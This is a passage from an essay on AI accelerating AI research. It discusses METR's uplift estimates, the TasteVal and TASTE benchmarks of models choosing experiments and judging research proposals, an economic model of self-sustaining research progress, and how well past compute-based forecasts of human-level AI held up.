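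But the estimate is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and that different choices in the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The benchmarks are also running out of hard questions, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in METR's tests of public models.

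Readers drew very different conclusions from this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. He quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that Anthropic seems to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz gives more weight to METR's judgment about evidence he can't see, while Naam gives more weight to work that agents have finished. The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because a company could double its pace with agents that reliably complete only short tasks if its researchers run thousands of them.

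### What TasteVal adds

Research involves deciding which experiments are worth running as well as writing code, and for most AI research the computing power for experiments is scarce. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separately measured the ability to choose experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended research problems, on subjects such as choosing training data. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, but a second, fixed AI agent writes all the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. They also recruited 24 experienced researchers, gave them the same coding agent and chip time, and kept the best human attempt on each problem. If the best human attempt needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model has a "compute multiplier" of 2.

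The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

But final scores showed no such acceleration. The quality of a model's best result, regardless of how long it took, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two trends can differ because progress on a research problem usually slows. Near the end of a run, a slightly better approach can save many hours while improving the result only a little. The three-month doubling therefore doesn't mean that AI research became twice as good every three months.

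Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the submissions by originality, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. About 1,600 further experiments from the best runs contained none either. The experts' submissions also had none, so the models didn't necessarily fall short of people on these problems. The eight problems, of 40 hours each, could be won without new ideas, but frontier research may require them. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, as is usual in real research, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, although the sample was too small to be sure.

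TasteVal does not test how well models choose research problems. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing and an estimated 77 percent for the researchers with one another. So at least one model was still well below experts at judging which research is worth doing.

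The important quantity for an intelligence explosion is how much each gain in ability speeds up the next, the exponent that Chalmers and Yudkowsky lacked. A 2026 economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues makes it measurable. In their model, AI research sustains its own growth if each additional ECI point raises effective research effort by more than about 15 percent. From the speedups that companies had reported, they estimated an increase of about 9 percent, which is below that threshold.

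Their estimate left out improvements in the choice of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the multiplier doubles with every 4.6 ECI points, so each point raises the value of the computing power used for experiments by about 15 percent. With this included, progress sustains itself if a parameter for the return to better researchers is above 0.21. Cunningham and colleagues put that parameter between 0.15 and 0.3. The 0.21 threshold applies only if AI directs every experiment. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the condition for self-sustaining progress is harder to meet, and it cannot be met once experiments take more than about 30 percent of the budget.

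That puts the estimates on both sides of the threshold, so a small error could change the answer. Jaffe and Sherburn also put their rate into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model by Kokotajlo and others, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that a trend measured over less than a year on single-chip problems will continue and apply to full-scale research.

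The measurements show that the feedback exists and is no longer small at some companies. It isn't yet clear whether the feedback strengthens from one generation of models to the next, because a single doubling of pace is consistent with an explosion, steady growth or a gain that soon levels off. People could also interrupt the feedback. When OpenAI published its earlier figures in September, its chief scientist called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Such a slowdown is one of the "defeaters" that Chalmers had allowed for.

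### Two readings of the forecasts

There is now much better evidence than Moravec had in 1998 that computing power determines how fast AI advances. The training method behind AlexNet dates from the 1980s. It began to beat its rivals at recognizing images once researchers had fast graphics processors and a million labeled pictures, and it kept improving as they added more of both. McCarthy's view that a clever enough programmer could have made the machines of the 1970s intelligent looks wrong as a guide to research, whatever may be possible in principle. On this reading, the extrapolators understood that abundant computation would bring intelligence within reach, at a time when most AI researchers thought speed hardly mattered.

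The forecasters extrapolated only the price of chips, which turned out to be a small part of the change. In recent years, training compute has grown about fivefold a year, algorithms have improved about threefold a year, and chips' computing power per dollar has risen 49 percent a year. Compute and algorithms together give a 15-fold annual gain, of which cheaper chips account for roughly 15 percent on a logarithmic scale. If nobody had spent more on a training run than AlexNet cost in 2012, reaching 10²⁴ operations would have taken 21 doublings of price-performance. At two years per doubling, that would have happened in 2054 instead of 2022.

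Nobody arguing in 2001 or 2005 accounted for companies that would spend billions on one model, or for an internet full of text to train it on. The first reading is right about what AI needed, and the second explains how a forecast can come close to the right year despite a poor estimate of how that need would be met. The clearest example is Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI, which allowed ten years for the software after $1,000 hardware matched the brain. On the actual trend, that hardware arrives in about 2039, so if he had known chip prices perfectly, he would have predicted human-level AI for about 2049.
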